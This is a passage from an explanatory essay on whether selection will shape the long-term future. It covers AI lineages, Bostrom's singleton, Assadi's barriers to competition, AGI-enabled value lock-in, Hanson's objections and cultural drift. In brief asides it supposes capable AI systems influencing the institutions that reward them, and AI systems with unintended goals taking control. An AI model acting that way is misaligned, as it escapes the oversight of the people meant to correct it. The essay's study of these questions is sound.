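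Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. The chance of failure is especially uncertain. It is the frequency of failures that would wipe out every instance that nobody restores, and there is no record of such events to estimate it from. The best share *p*/*c* also depends on the length of an AI generation, since *p* and *c* are both measured per cycle.

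Lo and Zhao usually assume that AI behavior immediately reaches the level that selection favors, although their simulations show that this can take many human generations. They also assume the effects of AI on human population growth instead of deriving them from an economic model. In rich countries, where people have far fewer children than they could afford, helpful AI might not raise birth rates.

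The model also leaves out AI systems that plan. Its lineages inherit a tendency to help and do not think about what humans will do next. A more capable system might predict which behavior humans will reward, or influence the institutions that decide what to reward. The model also omits selection by companies, which Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on. If developers keep deciding which AI systems reproduce, their choices could matter more than who restores a lineage after a failure.

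## When governments, agreements or defences hold selection back

Developers who decide which AI systems to copy and which to withdraw can override the competition that would otherwise select among them. A government, a treaty or a secure border could do the same for families, settlers or copied minds, and forecasts based on open competition would then fail. Selection requires heritable differences in growth, so an authority can stop it either by keeping new variants from appearing or by changing how fast each variant grows.

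### Singletons and the rules of competition

Bostrom considers both methods as ways to protect what he calls eudaemonic agents, minds that stay conscious and spend time on things like friendship, art and play. He doubts that preventing rival variants could work on its own. Even if every mind copied itself perfectly, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure or outsource most of their thinking to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the starting population.

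He prefers to change which traits are profitable. Banning the outsourcing of mental work would sacrifice its efficiency. Taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds would sacrifice less, because outsourcing would continue where it brings the greatest returns. Other kinds of agents would not have to disappear. Robots without consciousness, for example, could increase the resources eudaemonic agents have, even while reducing their share of the total.

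Suppose outsourcers multiply by 1.10 per period and eudaemonic agents by 1.00, and each group makes up half of a society. If a tax lowers the first factor by 0.05 and a subsidy raises the second by 0.05, both groups multiply by 1.05 and their shares stay equal. But a neighboring society of only untaxed outsourcers still multiplies by 1.10. If the two societies start at the same size, the taxed one is a hundredth as large as its neighbor after about 99 periods.

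Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long. If a smaller power protects its eudaemonic citizens at the expense of productivity, selection reappears among the powers themselves. Powers that foresee this may abandon such policies before any rival overtakes them.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. So could a moral code whose followers favor one another, if enough people adopt it that everyone else gains by joining. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

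People who value eudaemonic minds might instead spend their own money to protect them, but Bostrom thinks they would spend too little. Even if a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each has a reason to spend the money on something else. More productive agents might also take the eudaemonic agents' property or influence governments to pass laws against their interests.

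A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state because there would be no rivals to overtake it if it ruined its economy, and no other country where its people could move or find reforms to copy. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long growth of political units from bands to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance and lie detection. He adds that cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to establish.

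### Assadi's three barriers

Assadi argues that three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, coordination among many independent powers, and a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its competitors without losing control of its own future.

No government, agreement or defence protected most foragers from the spread of farming. No government or treaty could cover the Stone Age world, and only foragers on remote islands had a strong defence, the sea, which lasted until ships could reach them. Some people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean still forage today.

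A world government could form through agreement or conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent. If a country that already produced 15 percent made a similar leap, it might end up with about 95 percent and be able to conquer the rest. If many countries grew faster at about the same time, the balance of power might hardly change. A unifying force could also come from somewhere unexpected. Someone in the year 600 predicting which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

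The government would also have to last. Earth may be able to support complex life for another billion years or more, and a government that survived for a million years would cover only about 0.1 percent of that time.

Groups sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places, moved over one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

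Rivals may fail to reach a bargain even when they agree on the facts. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 percent of the disputed resources, but it might then use its gains to demand more. Assadi considers ways to make promises binding, including money held in escrow and robots that both sides build to enforce a treaty. However, one side could hide a flaw in the robots' software. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants had to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly approve fakes. The winning program could count an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

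Assadi combines the three barriers into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If these probabilities were, for illustration, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound would be 0.15. Assadi argues that only someone with very confident beliefs about the barriers can dismiss the possibility, but does not defend any particular estimate. If all three probabilities were equal, each would have to be below about 0.22 for the bound to fall below 0.01.

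The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a barrier can exist and later fail. If a fifth of the world governments in the example collapsed and competition then determined the future, the probability would rise from 0.15 to 0.25. Assadi also adjusts for extinction, which would end competition too. With a 10 percent chance of extinction beforehand, 0.15 becomes 0.135.

The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three barriers are absent, but this assumption is open to doubt. Christiano's patient altruists, for example, could compete as well as anyone else while keeping their values, so unrestrained competition might still lead to a future that many people would have chosen. Selection might also be too weak to push the world in any particular direction. If the probability of an evolutionary future without the barriers were only 80 percent, the bound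 would fall to 0.12.

### AI institutions that could fix values

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say values are locked in when powerful actors could once have adopted many different values, but only a much smaller set remains likely.

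Past governments have fallen to invasions and rebellions, or changed as leaders died and new technologies spread. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war. An institution that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and its AI soldiers would not join a coup if they reliably shared its goals. Longer lives for human leaders might matter less. Finnveden and his coauthors cite an analysis by Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without aging.

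The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written rules don't settle many new cases, but an AI system that understood the rules could judge those cases. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (William MacAskill, 2025) compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Keeping several copies would protect the AI system's data. If each copy of an item had a one-in-a-million chance of corruption every year, a single copy would probably fail within a few million years. If the institution kept five copies, compared them once a year and repaired any that disagreed with the majority, it would lose the item only if at least three failed in the same year. The chance of that is about 10⁻¹⁷ a year, or one in 100 million over a billion years. More copies could protect larger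 amounts of data. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so they would have to be far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor could not destroy them all.

Storing an AI system's values perfectly does not guarantee that they stay constant, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version for important decisions, explaining the situation to several copies in different ways, and letting them debate the answer. A very cautious institution could ban philosophical arguments that might change its values, or halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their case than about storage. They also assume that people will learn to give AI systems the intended goals, and they expect AI systems with other goals to take control if people fail.

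All this concerns only what is possible, but the report also gives a simple reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If society has a constant chance each year of entering a state it will not leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent a year, the probability is 63 percent within 1,000 years and more than 99.99 percent within 10,000.

MacAskill thinks much of this could happen soon. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Leaders might preserve their values by living indefinitely, or by creating citizens who approve of the regime and so need no surveillance. Values could also last without a world government if rival countries let AI systems enforce a permanent treaty, provided each side could verify the systems' goals.

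A regime would not need all these powers at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 periods, the government would have ruled for about 1.3 million years.

Longer periods are not enough to make the government's power permanent. If it had a 5 percent chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 42 percent chance of surviving all 17, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 5 percent and halved each period, it would have about a 90 percent chance of never falling. The argument therefore holds only if the government reduces its risks faster than new ones appear.

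Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, and he counts lock-in among the weakest points of that argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies many of the missing details, but no one can test in advance whether an institution would stay stable for millions of years.

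### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that governments can end selection without unacceptable downsides. One reason he gives in the 2021 Overcoming Bias post on evolved values is that selection would favor people who gain influence over whoever controls reproduction.

Selection can continue even if the population never grows. Suppose a government holds the population constant by issuing permits to have children, and people who court officials get 1 percent more permits than others and pass the habit on to their children. The share of people who court officials would rise from 1 to 99 percent in about 920 generations.

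The government could remove this advantage by giving everyone the same number of permits and having incorruptible AI systems enforce the rule. Courting officials would then have no effect on fitness. But a rule that no one could influence couldn't be corrected if it turned out to be bad. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change policy by voting. Voting would bring back some selection for influence, though over voters instead of officials. Bostrom's singleton could also adjust taxes and subsidies when a harmful trait began to spread, but people might then compete to influence the adjustments.

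Hanson also worries that a civilization that stops changing may decay. *Will World Government Rot?* (Hanson 2021) compares world government to several things that deteriorate. Large software systems become harder to change until someone replaces them, and legal codes become more tangled. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, though they are no more likely to die. Empires rise and fall. A 2023 study of premodern states, which Hanson later added as a reference, found that the states became more vulnerable as they aged.

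The comparisons do not settle whether a world government would decay, because biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep innovating. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would resemble, and asks whether a simple, modular one could avoid decay. One commenter suggests a world government should handle planet-wide threats and basic rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units. Bostrom similarly proposes that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within it.

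Resetting AI systems to their original state would correct accidental changes in their goals, but this is only a partial answer because Hanson's explanation of software decay does not depend on copying errors. Programmers make one change after another to suit new hardware and customers, until the parts depend on one another too much. A world government that had to adapt its laws to new circumstances could have the same problem, even if its AI systems preserved its original purpose. It could avoid the problem by stopping all change, but it would then give up the growth and discovery that Hanson wants to protect.

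Finally, a static civilization might meet what Hanson calls "grabby aliens", who expand into the space around them. Finnveden and colleagues accept this as an exception to their claim, but reply that values can still count as locked in if they last a billion years before contact. After contact, a strong defensive advantage might let the civilization keep its territory, though not its dominance. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the coordination problem would return with every new civilization encountered.

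Decay would at least end a bad government. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson calls a competent world government with bad values the most worrisome possibility.

### When chance outweighs fitness

Selection can also be too weak to determine the future, even when nobody blocks it. Types still grow at different rates, but other causes of change have a larger effect. A singleton, by contrast, changes or removes the differences in growth.

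One of these causes is genetic drift, the change that results when some individuals leave more offspring than others by chance. These chance differences average out in a large population but not in a small one. In an asexual population of constant size N, a fitness advantage of s reliably determines which type takes over only if s is much larger than 1/N. If s is much smaller than 1/N, the result depends almost entirely on chance.

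If two types start with equal numbers, the fitter one takes over with a probability of approximately

1/(1 + e^(−Ns)).

The table gives this probability for an advantage of 0.1 percent per generation.

| Population size | N × s | Chance that the fitter type takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the smallest population, random drift alone would eliminate one of the two types in about 140 generations on average, while selection alone would take about 4,600 generations to raise the fitter type from 50 to 99 percent of the population.

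In a population of billions, even an advantage of one in a million is large compared with 1/N. But if whole cultures compete and each keeps or loses its norms as a unit, N may be the number of cultures. If there are 1,000 equally sized cultures and half of them start with a set of norms that has a 1 percent advantage, those norms would almost certainly win, but with only ten cultures their chance would be about 52 percent.

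### Do modern cultures drift?

Since 2024, Hanson has argued that something similar has happened to human culture. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a talk in which he claimed that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last couple of centuries, many separate cultures have merged into a few large ones, and wars and famines now eliminate fewer cultures. Most cultural change therefore happens within cultures, where selection does less to remove norms that harm the whole group.

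Norms are changing unusually fast. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), an interview about the theory, lists among its topics falling fertility as a symptom of drift, and the convergence of elites around the world. If elites everywhere adopt the same norm, few societies remain that could outgrow the others by rejecting it.

This is mostly a different process from genetic drift. It belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which can outweigh selection and may have done so when birth rates fell.

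Critics object that "drift" suggests aimless movement, while many modern changes have a clear direction. Some instead see a conflict between levels of selection, where a norm can spread within a culture because it benefits the people who adopt it, even if it weakens the culture in competition with others. On this view, selection is still strong but acts on individuals or ideas rather than whole cultures. A culture could then police harmful norms without needing more competition from outside.

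The name may matter less than the result, and *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (Hanson, 2024) suggests that "maladaptive culture" might be a better term, which fits either explanation. But the term invites another objection, that "maladaptive" needs a standard. If the standard is population growth, low fertility is a failure by definition, even if people prefer smaller families. Hanson predicts that low-fertility cultures will shrink relative to faster-growing ones, and one can accept this prediction without accepting growth as a goal. Some critics, however, think forecasts of an Amish takeover extend present trends much too far.

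Locking in good norms would not solve the problem by itself, since people who favor harmful norms could use the same methods. Greater competition between civilizations would strengthen selection, but it is hard to combine with free trade, migration and common markets, which bring cultures closer together. If competition worked by letting failing cultures collapse, it could also bring back some of the suffering that such selection used to involve.
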